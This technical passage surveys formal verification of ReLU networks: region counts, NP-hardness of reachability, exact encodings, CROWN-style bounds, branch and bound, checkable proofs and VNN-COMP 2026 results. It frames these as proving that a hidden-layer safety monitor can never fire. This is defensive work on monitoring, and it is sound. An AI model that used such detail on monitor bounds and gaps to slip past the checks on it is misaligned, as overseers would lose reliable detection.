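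These results for deeper networks cover only the four definitions that depend on the function alone, and not activation regions, which a region-by-region verifier visits. For networks with one hidden layer, it is an open problem whether a fast algorithm can approximate the count well.

### Why a huge count does not rule out a proof

The pessimistic argument is that a proof has to deal with every region, and a realistic network has more regions than any computer could visit. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) makes the weaker claim that exponential region counts "merely suggest" that verification is hard.

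One weakness of the argument is that a proof about an input set $X$ involves only the regions that meet $X$. A unit that stays on, or stays off, throughout $X$ does not divide it into regions. Call a unit *unstable* if computed bounds cannot show that it is always on or always off over $X$. With $U$ unstable units, at most $2^U$ on/off patterns occur in $X$. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that, for an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and input changes of up to 0.1, bounds showed that an average of about 1,553 units were always on and 3,130 always off, which left 121 unstable. This reduces the upper bound on the number of patterns from about $10^{1446}$ to about $3 \times 10^{36}$.

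Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) build an extreme case in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. They pass each input coordinate $x$ through $c + \max(0, \alpha - x) + \max(0, x - \beta)$, which equals $c$ whenever $x$ is between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $X$ is a box inside those limits, the rest of the network receives the same vector for every input in $X$. $X$ therefore lies in a single linear region, however large the rest of the network is and however many regions it has elsewhere.

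Restricting the inputs to $X$ helps only to a limited extent. In the MNIST networks of Hanin and Rolnick, the average distance from a random input to the nearest boundary was between $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ for $N$ units. If the same rule held for 3,072 units, the distance would be less than 0.0005, so an input set of useful size would usually meet many regions. The upper bound of $3 \times 10^{36}$ is also still far too high for listing every region to be feasible.

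Nevertheless, the solver needed only 3.52 seconds on average for the classifier with 121 unstable units. A single bound can cover many regions, so the solver did not have to visit them one at a time. In the square, the loose bound of 4 on the score would be enough if the alarm threshold were 5, and one addition would replace all four linear programs. Adding 1,000 units that each raise the score by at most 0.0005 could create about half a million regions, but it would raise the bound only to 4.5.

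Convexity can also make the regions irrelevant. A sum of ReLUs of affine functions, with non-negative weights, is convex, so its largest value over a box occurs at a corner. Troxell and colleagues use this fact to build test problems whose answers they know in advance. In the square, the score $h_1 + h_2$ equals 2, 2, 0 and 0 at the four corners. This gives the exact maximum of 2 without any linear program, and four evaluations would be enough for a thousand such units too. (The number of corners doubles with every additional input, so this shortcut has its own problem with dimension.)

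A verifier never needs to count the regions, so the hardness of counting them does not support the pessimistic argument. For example, suppose the output of the graph network above is the sum of all its units. Counting the network's regions is #P-hard, but it is easy to see that the output is never negative, because every term is at least zero. Deciding reachability is also NP-hard in general, but that requires a separate proof.

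### Why a small count may not help

A second construction by Stargalla and colleagues shows that a problem can be hard even when the network has few linear regions. They start from a logical formula in $n$ true-or-false variables and build a network with two hidden layers and $n$ inputs. If some assignment makes the formula true, the output is positive near the corresponding input. If no assignment does, the output is zero everywhere and the network has exactly one linear region. If a monitor flags positive outputs, proving that it never raises an alarm amounts to proving that no assignment makes the formula true, and no known method does that efficiently for all formulas.

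The single linear region doesn't help the verifier, which can read only the activation regions from the weights. This network has at least $4^n$ activation regions, since some first-layer units switch at 0, ½ and 1 along each input. With 20 variables, more than a trillion of them make up the one linear region.

A small number of activation regions is much more useful, provided the verifier can find them among the $2^N$ conceivable patterns. For one hidden layer, *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* uses a known algorithm that enumerates the regions of a hyperplane arrangement without trying every pattern. The whole verification takes time polynomial in the number of units when the input and output dimensions are fixed, but exponential in the input dimension. For $\ell - 1$ hidden layers of width at most $n$, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural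 Network Verification* gives a running time of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ times a polynomial in the size of the network.

Redesigning the network may not avoid this computation. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* also gives a polynomial-time method for two-level lattice networks, which store each of their affine functions explicitly. However, some deep networks compute exponentially many different affine functions, so their lattice versions would be exponentially large.

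### Measured times and the uses of a count

In tools that list regions, the number of regions predicts the running time well. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* reports that the time to list the regions of lattice networks grew at almost the same rate as the number of regions. The time for full verification varied more, because the tool stopped as soon as it found a violation.

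Two papers on control systems report similar patterns. Both verify barrier functions, which engineers use to prove that a system never enters an unsafe state. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), listing the regions took longer when there were more of them and took up most of the total time. In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023), the running time depended most on the dimension of the system's state, which is the network's input. All three results come from methods that visit regions one by one, so a strong link between region count and running time is unsurprising.

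For solvers that do not list regions, the theoretical counts are a poor guide to solve time. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* compares two networks with identical architectures, for which every formula above gives the same bounds. Verifying one took roughly 100 times as long as verifying the other. Across the paper's networks, solve time followed the number of unstable units more closely than the total number of units. It also depended on how many wrong labels the solver could rule out early. The comparison does not include the actual number of regions in each trained network, so we cannot tell whether that number would have predicted solve time better.

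In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) use the number of linear regions, the share of stable units and solver effort as indicators on three benchmark problems. They find that redundancy in a network increases the computation needed to optimise over it.

Unstable units matter because a solver may have to consider both states of each one. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) calculates that the worst-case number of subproblems grows as $2^U$, where $U$ is the number of unstable units, so settling the states of ten more units would divide that number by 1,024. Actual savings can be far smaller. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a verifier that spends extra time proving units stable. On one problem, this reduced the total time from just over 300 seconds to just over 200.

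The number of unstable units also doesn't fully predict how much work a proof takes. Troxell and colleagues build networks from differences of the form $\max(0, s+b) - \max(0, s+c)$ with $b > c$. Each difference is at least zero for every value of $s$, so the proof takes one line however many units are unstable. A verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately may still compute a negative lower bound, and adding more pairs can increase this error.

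Researchers originally used region counts to measure capacity, meaning how complicated a function a network can represent, and still do. Serra and colleagues counted the regions exactly in MNIST networks with two hidden layers and 22 units in total. They found initial evidence that accuracy was related to the count when both layers had at least four units. When one layer was very narrow, a network could have many regions and still classify poorly.

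For certification, a count of linear regions is most useful as an upper bound on the computation needed to enumerate them. If a monitored layer depends on only a few input dimensions, the formulas can show in advance that a complete search will finish in an acceptable time. When the bound is $10^{748}$, they show only that the verifier needs a method that does not check each region individually.

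## How to prove that a flagged region is unreachable

Most current verifiers bound a monitor's score over many regions at once and divide the problem further only where the bound is too loose. Other methods visit the regions one at a time, or give an exact description of the network to a general-purpose solver. All these methods require the question to be stated in the same form.

### The monitor as a verification query

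A verifier takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, and looks for an input that satisfies both conditions. For a linear probe at layer $\ell$ with weights $w$, constant $b$ and threshold $t$, the query takes three steps to build:

1. Delete every layer after $\ell$.
2. Add a linear layer with the single output $g(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b - t$.
3. Ask for an $x \in X$ with $g(x) > 0$.

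Any such $x$ sets off the alarm, so the flagged region is unreachable exactly when the search has no solution. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the field's standard files also define a counterexample, so the answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that the tool has proved the property. The older version of the file format could not express linear arithmetic constraints, which is a practical reason to put the probe's weighted sum inside the network.

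If $F$ is a polyhedron with several inequalities, the added layer has one output for each. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses this construction. A counterexample must satisfy all the inequalities at once, so bounding them separately may not be enough. Suppose a monitor on the two-unit network from the square raises an alarm when $h_1 \ge 1.5$ and $h_2 \ge 1.5$. The input $(1,1)$ satisfies the first condition and $(1,-1)$ the second, but no input satisfies both, because $h_1 + h_2$ never exceeds 2. One more ReLU can merge two outputs into their minimum, since $\min(a,b) = a - \max(0, a-b)$.

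For the original monitor on that network, the added output is $h_1 + h_2 - 2.5$, and the verifier has to show that it is negative on the whole square.

### Reachability is NP-complete

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) stated that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) identified flaws in both parts of the argument and repaired them.

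Katz and colleagues proposed using an input that reaches $F$ as the short proof that $F$ is reachable, but inputs are vectors of real numbers, and they gave no reason why one with reasonably few digits must exist. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per unit. A linear program then checks whether any input with that pattern reaches $F$. It follows that reachability can be decided in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs.

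To show that the problem is hard, Sälzer and Lange turn a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "$X_0$ or $X_1$ or not $X_2$", and asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The network has one input $x_i$ between 0 and 1 for each variable, and its single hidden layer contains two kinds of parts:

- For each variable, two ReLUs compute $\max(0, \tfrac12 - x_i) + \max(0, x_i - \tfrac12)$. This is the distance from $x_i$ to ½, and it reaches its maximum of ½ only when $x_i$ is 0 or 1.
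- For each clause, one ReLU computes a penalty. For the clause above it is $\max(0,\ 1 - x_0 - x_1 - (1 - x_2))$. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the penalty is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.

The output $y$ is the sum of the distances minus the sum of the penalties. With $n$ variables, $y$ is at most $n/2$, and it equals $n/2$ only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A monitor that raises an alarm at $y \ge n/2$ can therefore go off if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

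This monitor is a linear probe on one ReLU layer, with a box as its input set, so even the simplest case of the central claim is hard. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even when each weight and constant can only be 0, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends the hardness result to networks in which every unit is a ReLU.

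These results concern the worst case. The networks in the proof encode logic puzzles and need more inputs as the puzzles grow. A trained network may be much easier to check. Still, the results explain why every known exact method can take exponential time.

### Walking from region to region

One exact method is to continue the walk between neighbouring regions, described earlier, until it has covered $X$. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) does this with a queue of activation patterns. The algorithm takes a pattern from the queue, flips one unit at a time, and uses a linear program to test whether any input has the new pattern. If one does, the new pattern joins the queue. One network in the paper has a single layer of 20 units and two inputs between −1 and 1. The input square contains 91 regions, out of about a million conceivable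 patterns. In the worst case, though, the search has to test every pattern.

Vincent and Schwager point out that a walk needs to keep in memory only the on/off patterns it has visited, and can move everything else to external storage. Methods that push the whole input set through the network layer by layer have to keep all their intermediate polyhedra in memory, and they give no usable result if they stop early. The largest example they analyse, a system for steering an aircraft along a runway, has about 100,000 regions.

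For local robustness, the order in which a search visits regions matters. GeoCert (Jordan et al.) keeps the faces it has found in a queue sorted by distance from the starting input, and always takes the nearest. If that face lies on the classifier's decision boundary, its distance is the exact radius of the largest safe ball. Otherwise the algorithm enters the region behind the face and adds that region's faces to the queue. At any point in the search, the distance reached so far is a proved safe radius.

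Suppose the two-unit monitor has a threshold of 1.5 and the starting input is $(0.5, 0)$. In this region the score is $2x_1$, so the alarm boundary is the line $x_1 = 0.75$, which is 0.25 away from the input. The two diagonals are about 0.35 away. Because the alarm boundary is closer, GeoCert processes it first and stops after examining one of the four regions.

All three algorithms are complete because the number of regions is finite, but to prove unreachability over a fixed $X$, they have to visit every region that meets $X$. Stopping early helps only if the walk finds an input that sets off the alarm, or if a proof over a smaller ball than planned is enough.

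### Exact encodings

A second exact approach describes the whole network as one set of constraints and uses a solver to search for a solution. As before, each ReLU adds the constraint that it is either off, with $h = 0$, or on, with $h = z$, where $z$ is its input and $h$ is its output.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether a logical combination of arithmetic statements can be true, and they accept such conditions directly. A straightforward encoding of $n$ ReLUs can produce $2^n$ cases, and Katz and colleagues report that this also happens in practice.

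Their algorithm, Reluplex, delays choosing between the cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that starts from a trial assignment and repairs one violation after another. Reluplex also temporarily allows $h$ to differ from the ReLU of $z$. In the two-unit example, it might try $x = (1, 0)$ with $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 1.5$. This gives the required score of 2.5, but $h_2$ should be 1 because $x_1 - x_2 = 1$. Correcting $h_2$ lowers the score to 2, and raising $h_1$ to compensate violates the other ReLU constraint. When such repairs do not settle the question, the algorithm picks a ReLU and treats its on and off cases separately.

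Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove properties of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. For example, they proved that a network always advises that the course is clear when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

Mixed-integer programming replaces the either-or condition with a switch $a$ that must be 0 or 1. If $l$ and $u$ are known bounds on the ReLU's input, so that $l \le z \le u$ with $l < 0 < u$, the constraints are

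$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l(1-a).$$

When $a = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $h = z$. When $a = 0$, the first and third force $h = 0$, and the second then requires $z \le 0$. The encoding is exact, so a solver that handles it correctly is sound and complete.

### Intervals and the triangle relaxation

A relaxation trades exactness for speed by replacing the true reachable set with a larger set that is easier to compute with. Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind, computes an upper bound on a pre-activation from the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. The ReLU then turns an interval $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$, and the next layer repeats the calculation. In the two-unit example, this gives the box found earlier and its bound of 4, because interval arithmetic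 ignores the fact that the two units share inputs.

The triangle relaxation partly accounts for the shared inputs by bounding each ReLU's output in terms of its own input. Only unstable units, those with $l < 0 < u$, need it, because the others are already linear.

Over the interval from $l$ to $u$, the graph of the ReLU runs flat from $(l, 0)$ to $(0,0)$ and then rises to $(u, u)$. The smallest convex set that contains this bent line is the triangle with those three corners. Its two lower sides are $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$. Its upper side is the straight line through $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, which has slope $u/(u-l)$:

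$$h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The mixed-integer encoding gives the same triangle if the switch $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on $h$ are then equal at $a = (z-l)/(u-l)$, where both are $u(z-l)/(u-l)$, the upper edge of the triangle.

In the example, $l = -2$ and $u = 2$ for both units, so the upper side is $h \le z/2 + 1$. Adding the two units gives

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

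The variable $x_2$ now cancels, which was not possible with interval arithmetic. But the upper bound of 3 is still above the threshold of 2.5. At the input $(1, 0)$ each unit outputs 1, while its triangle allows 1.5. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU over this interval, so the remaining error comes from relaxing the two units separately.

A linear-programming solver can use all three sides of every triangle at once. CROWN, which *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes and then improves, takes less computation. It works backwards through the network from the score to the inputs, replacing each unstable ReLU with a line. To bound the score from above, it uses the upper side of the triangle for each ReLU that adds to the score, and a lower line $h \ge \alpha z$ for each ReLU that lowers it. The lower line is valid for every slope $\alpha$ from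 0 to 1.

The choice of $\alpha$ affects how tight the bound is. For a probe that computes $h_1 - h_2$, the upper bound is $(x_1+x_2)/2 + 1 - \alpha(x_1 - x_2)$. Its largest value over the square is 3 with $\alpha = 1$ and 2, the true maximum, with $\alpha = 0$. Because every allowed slope gives a sound bound, a verifier can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent, and an imperfect adjustment only leaves the bound looser than it could be. These calculations also run well on graphics processors, unlike linear-programming solvers.

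Interval and triangle bounds are sound but incomplete.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns these fast bounds into a complete method. If the bound on the whole problem is too loose, the verifier picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into two branches, one with the unit on and one with it off. The unit is linear in each branch, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The verifier computes a new bound for each branch, drops the branches whose bound is below the threshold, and splits the others again.

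Here is the whole search for the two-unit example:

| Branch | Bound on the score | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | $x_1 + 2$ | 3 | Split on unit 1 |
| Unit 1 off | $(x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$ | 2 | Closed |
| Unit 1 on | $(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$ | 3 | Split on unit 2 |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 on | $2x_1$ | 2 | Closed |
| Unit 1 on, unit 2 off | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | Closed |

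The square has four regions, but three closed branches are enough to prove that the alarm cannot fire. The branch with unit 1 off covers two regions, the bottom and left triangles. Its bound rules out the alarm in both, so the proof does not need to split that branch on whether unit 2 is on.

The order of the splits affects the size of the search but not its soundness. According to Wang and colleagues, one widely used rule estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and picks the split with the largest estimate. A later rule computes actual bounds for a few leading candidates before choosing.

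Once a branch fixes every unstable unit as on or off, the network is affine there and the verifier can compute an exact answer. Branch and bound is therefore complete, provided the bounds include the constraints imposed by the splits. Consider a probe with the score $x_1 + x_2 - h_1$, where a skip connection supplies the first two terms. The score equals $\min(0, x_1 + x_2)$, so it is never positive. In the branch with unit 1 off, the score is $x_1 + x_2$. If the verifier omits this branch's constraint $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, it computes an upper bound of 2 and cannot finish the proof, because no unstable unit remains to split.

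Beta-CROWN builds the split into the bound with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. Since $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ in this branch, subtracting $\beta(x_1 + x_2)$ can only raise the expression:

$$x_1 + x_2 \;\le\; (1 - \beta)(x_1 + x_2).$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the useless bound of 2, $\beta = \tfrac12$ gives 1, and $\beta = 1$ gives the exact answer, 0. As with $\alpha$, every allowed value of $\beta$ gives a sound bound, and gradient ascent searches for a good value. Wang and colleagues report that this method was up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear-programming solvers. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, is built on this method.

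If time runs out, the largest bound among the remaining branches is still a sound bound on the score. The monitor's developer could raise the threshold to that value and have a certificate immediately, but the monitor would then flag less.

### Working backwards from the flagged region

If the proof fails, the developer will want to know which inputs might trigger the monitor. The *preimage* of $F$ is the set of inputs whose activations lie in $F$. Vincent and Schwager compute it exactly, one linear region at a time, but this becomes intractable when the network has many inputs. Björklund and colleagues approximate the preimage with polyhedra, using the same linear bounds as above.

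An upper bound on the score gives an outer approximation of the preimage, which is a set guaranteed to contain it. In the two-unit example the score is at most $x_1 + 2$, so an input can reach 2.5 only if $x_1 \ge 0.5$. This rules out three quarters of the square without any splitting. After the split on unit 1, the bound rules out the whole off branch. In the on branch it requires $3x_1 + x_2 \ge 3$, which leaves a triangle near the corner $(1,1)$ that covers about 4% of the square. The split on unit 2 rules out the triangle too. An empty outer approximation proves that $F$ is unreachable. Otherwise, the approximation is the part of $X$ that still has to be checked.

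A lower bound gives a set that lies entirely inside the preimage, where the monitor always raises an alarm. Suppose the threshold is 1. Since $h \ge z$ for every ReLU, the score is at least $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2) = 2x_1$, so the monitor flags every input with $x_1 \ge 0.5$. These inputs make up 80% of all those it flags. The bound therefore guarantees that the monitor misses nothing in this set, which the verifier finds by itself, although someone still has to decide whether the harmful inputs lie inside it.

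Björklund and colleagues focus on these inner approximations. Their algorithm, an improved version of PREMAP, splits unstable ReLUs and builds a separate polyhedron for each branch. It uses random samples to estimate how much of the preimage the polyhedra cover and to choose the next split. An error in the estimate can make the search less efficient, but every input in the polyhedra still has the proved property. The new version was at least ten times faster on control problems and handled convolutional traffic-sign networks that the original could not.

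### Proofs that a separate program can check

When a verifier finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. Rounding complicates this slightly. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues gave full points to counterexamples that missed an output condition by at most $10^{-4}$, but did not use them to overrule another tool's proof. A wrong "unsat" answer is more worrying than a wrong counterexample, yet verifiers normally provide no evidence for "unsat".

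*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) notes that leading verifiers have about 20,000 lines of code, and that some tools have been caught in competitions declaring false properties proved. The correct answers to the competition problems are generally unknown, so a wrong "unsat" may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. When Troxell and colleagues ran their test problems on popular verifiers, they found one implementation bug and several causes for concern about numerical tolerances.

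One solution is to have the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Branch and bound already provides the outline, a tree of splits. For the two-unit example, the tree has three leaves: unit 1 off, both units on, and unit 1 on with unit 2 off. The checker has to confirm that the leaves cover every case and that the alarm is impossible in each one. Confirming coverage is easy, because the checker only has to verify that every split has both an on branch and an off branch.

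For the second part, the proof can list multipliers. In the leaf with unit 1 off, an alarm would require $h_2 \ge 2.5$. The triangle gives $h_2 \le \tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 + 1$, and the square gives $x_1 \le 1$ and $-x_2 \le 1$. Multiplying the last two inequalities by ½ and adding them to the triangle's inequality gives $h_2 \le 2$, which contradicts $h_2 \ge 2.5$. By Farkas's lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The solver may use any method to find them, even an unreliable one, because wrong multipliers fail the check.

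*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced this kind of proof for verifiers that combine linear programming with case splits. Its checker walks through the tree and computes linear combinations, without division. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one set of multipliers grows linearly with the number of nonzero entries in the constraints and the length of the numbers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* uses fractions instead of rounded decimals, so the arithmetic is exact.

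The proof must also justify the bounds used to construct each triangle. The inequality for $h_2$ above is valid only because $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −2 and 2. In deep networks, verifiers derive such bounds through long chains of steps. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes proofs that record these steps as lemmas with their own multipliers.

Duong and colleagues' format omits the multipliers and records only the tree of on and off decisions. Verifiers that split on ReLUs can produce this tree with little extra work. The checker, about 800 lines of code, rebuilds the constraints at each leaf as a mixed-integer program and uses a commercial solver, Gurobi, to confirm that they have no solution. If Gurobi can show that a parent node's constraints have no solution, the checker skips the leaves below it.

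*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* tested a new proof checker on 400 true robustness properties of 16 networks with up to several thousand units, allowing 1,000 seconds for verification, proof generation and checking together. Paired with the verifier NeuralSAT, the new checker completed 363. The earlier verifier, Marabou, with its own checker, completed 70. Part of that gap comes from the verifiers' speed. On 54 problems that Marabou had verified, the slowest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with the new one.

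This approach requires trusting Gurobi, a large program that computes with rounded numbers. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against errors. Several solvers are less likely to all make the same mistake, but their agreement is weaker evidence than multipliers that a few lines of exact arithmetic can confirm.

Multiplier proofs need a trustworthy checker too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, and describes a replacement in Imandra, a language that supports proofs about the programs written in it. The verifier in *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) writes its proofs in Alethe, an existing proof format for SMT solvers, so an independent checker can read them. It produced valid proofs in the vast majority of tests.

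No known proof format keeps every proof of unreachability short. When a flagged region is reachable, an activation pattern is a short proof that it is. If every unreachable region also had a short proof, then NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Whether the two are equal is a major open problem. In practice, the proof trees that Duong and colleagues measured were usually manageable. Most had fewer than 2,000 leaves, but the largest had more than 10,000.

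A correct proof may also describe the wrong network. *TorchLean* (2026) warns that the network that runs may differ from the one a verifier analyses. It addresses this by defining the network in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, so that running the network and checking certificates rely on the same definition. Monitors of hidden layers are especially prone to this error, because someone has to cut the network exactly where the monitor reads it. If the monitor reads activations after a ReLU but the cut comes just before the ReLU, the checker can accept a valid proof about a vector that the monitor never receives.

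## What sizes of network and input set can be verified in 2026

The annual verification competition is the best public evidence of how far these methods scale. Ladner and colleagues report the 2026 results for 13 tools on up to 3,618 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Verifiers proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters but ran out of time on many properties of networks with fewer than 80,000, so the results don't establish a single maximum size.

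### How the competition works

Whoever proposes a benchmark (a set of related problems) also sets its time limits. The limits are supposed to total no more than six hours, so a benchmark with many problems allows little time for each. All tools run on cloud machines of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, used a machine with a single graphics processor.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if the guess is at least 94% likely to be right.

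In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and computes CROWN bounds but never splits a problem into cases, produced only 544 proofs.

A success rate of 94% does not carry over to neural networks in general. Almost a third of the problems come from one benchmark of very small text classifiers, which the two leading tools solved completely. The participants also propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones count. The totals don't measure progress from year to year either, because the problems change. The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks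 Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 competition had 30.

### Easy large networks and hard small ones

These are the results of α,β-CROWN on six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input dimension | Input set | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of flight states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Whole state space of a control task | 6 | 6 | 0 |
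| Two-level lattice | 17,000–67 million | 2 | The square from −2 to 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| cGAN | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Small ranges | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one or more pixels of an image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel value of an image, changed by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Verification took from seconds to days in those tests, and some runs never finished. In 2026, tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 problems, or six hours in total, and three tools solved every problem. PyRAT, one of the three, proved each of the first 45 properties in under three seconds, not counting start-up time.

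The lattice networks have up to 5,000 times as many parameters as ACAS Xu, though many of their weights are zero. They have only two inputs, and PyRAT took less than 20 seconds on each. The cGAN networks generate a road scene from five numbers and then estimate the distance to the vehicle in it. Some contain transformers, but α,β-CROWN settled all but one of the 21 problems.

VGG16 is an image classifier, and its 18 properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of them in under 30 seconds each. The other three took about 18 minutes each. A small input set can make even a very large network manageable. Changing one pixel affects at most 576 of the 3.2 million units in the network's first layer, because each of those units reads only a three-by-three patch of the image. The other units in that layer keep their exact values, so the verifier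 doesn't need to relax or split them.

The ViT benchmark uses two transformers that classify small images. They were designed to be easier to verify, with only two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. They also use batch normalization, which is affine after training, instead of layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector using that vector's own mean and spread. The input sets are tiny, letting each pixel value change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems undecided after 100 seconds each.

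That result understates its success on typical images, because the designers removed every image that a basic CROWN-style method could verify. They also removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded. Still, VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as these transformers, so parameter count alone cannot explain which problems are hard.

### More unstable neurons, same function

The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function. This separates the effect of unstable neurons from the effect of what the network computes.

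Here is one way such a rewrite can work. Suppose a ReLU's input $z$ lies between 1 and 3 throughout the input set, so the unit is always on and needs no relaxation. Before it reaches that ReLU, we can replace $z$ with

$$2 + \max(0,\, z-2) - \max(0,\, 2-z),$$

which equals $z$ for every value of $z$. Both new units are unstable. Bounding the first by its triangle and the second by zero gives the upper bound $(z+3)/2$. This is exact at $z = 3$ but too high by 1 at $z = 1$, and later layers inherit the error.

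The benchmark has 120 problems, some original and some rewritten, and the rewritten ones have three times the usual time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120. PyRAT, which had solved every ACAS Xu problem, solved 94. The best verifiers can therefore still succeed when there are extra unstable neurons, but the choice of verifier matters more.

### Networks trained to be verifiable

Developers can also train a network so that its bounds come out tight. This is called certified training, and it usually costs some accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include measurements on six image classifiers trained this way. For each classifier, α,β-CROWN tried to verify local robustness around 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

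| Images and largest pixel change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

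Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved robustness. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts, and those timeouts used about 35 days of computing. The wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 had the largest share of undecided images, at 14.33%.

The verifier times out on so many properties that it is unclear which network is better. At 2/255, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but if every undecided property were true, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%.

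The CIFAR-10 networks had far fewer timeouts at 8/255 than at 2/255, even though the input sets were larger. The networks tested at 8/255 were different and much less accurate, and an image that a network already misclassifies needs no search because it is its own counterexample. Even among correctly classified images, timeouts were rarer, at about 2% compared with 17% for the wide network at 2/255. A likely reason is that training for larger changes pushed these networks towards simpler functions with tighter bounds. For a fixed network, enlarging the input set can only make a property harder to satisfy.

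The 2026 competition used 60 of these problems, deliberately including many that had taken over 100 seconds or timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck 33.

### Local and global guarantees

The VGG16, ViT and certified-training results are all local, meaning that each proof covers only small changes to one chosen image. A local certificate for a monitor would likewise cover only the neighbourhood of one prompt.

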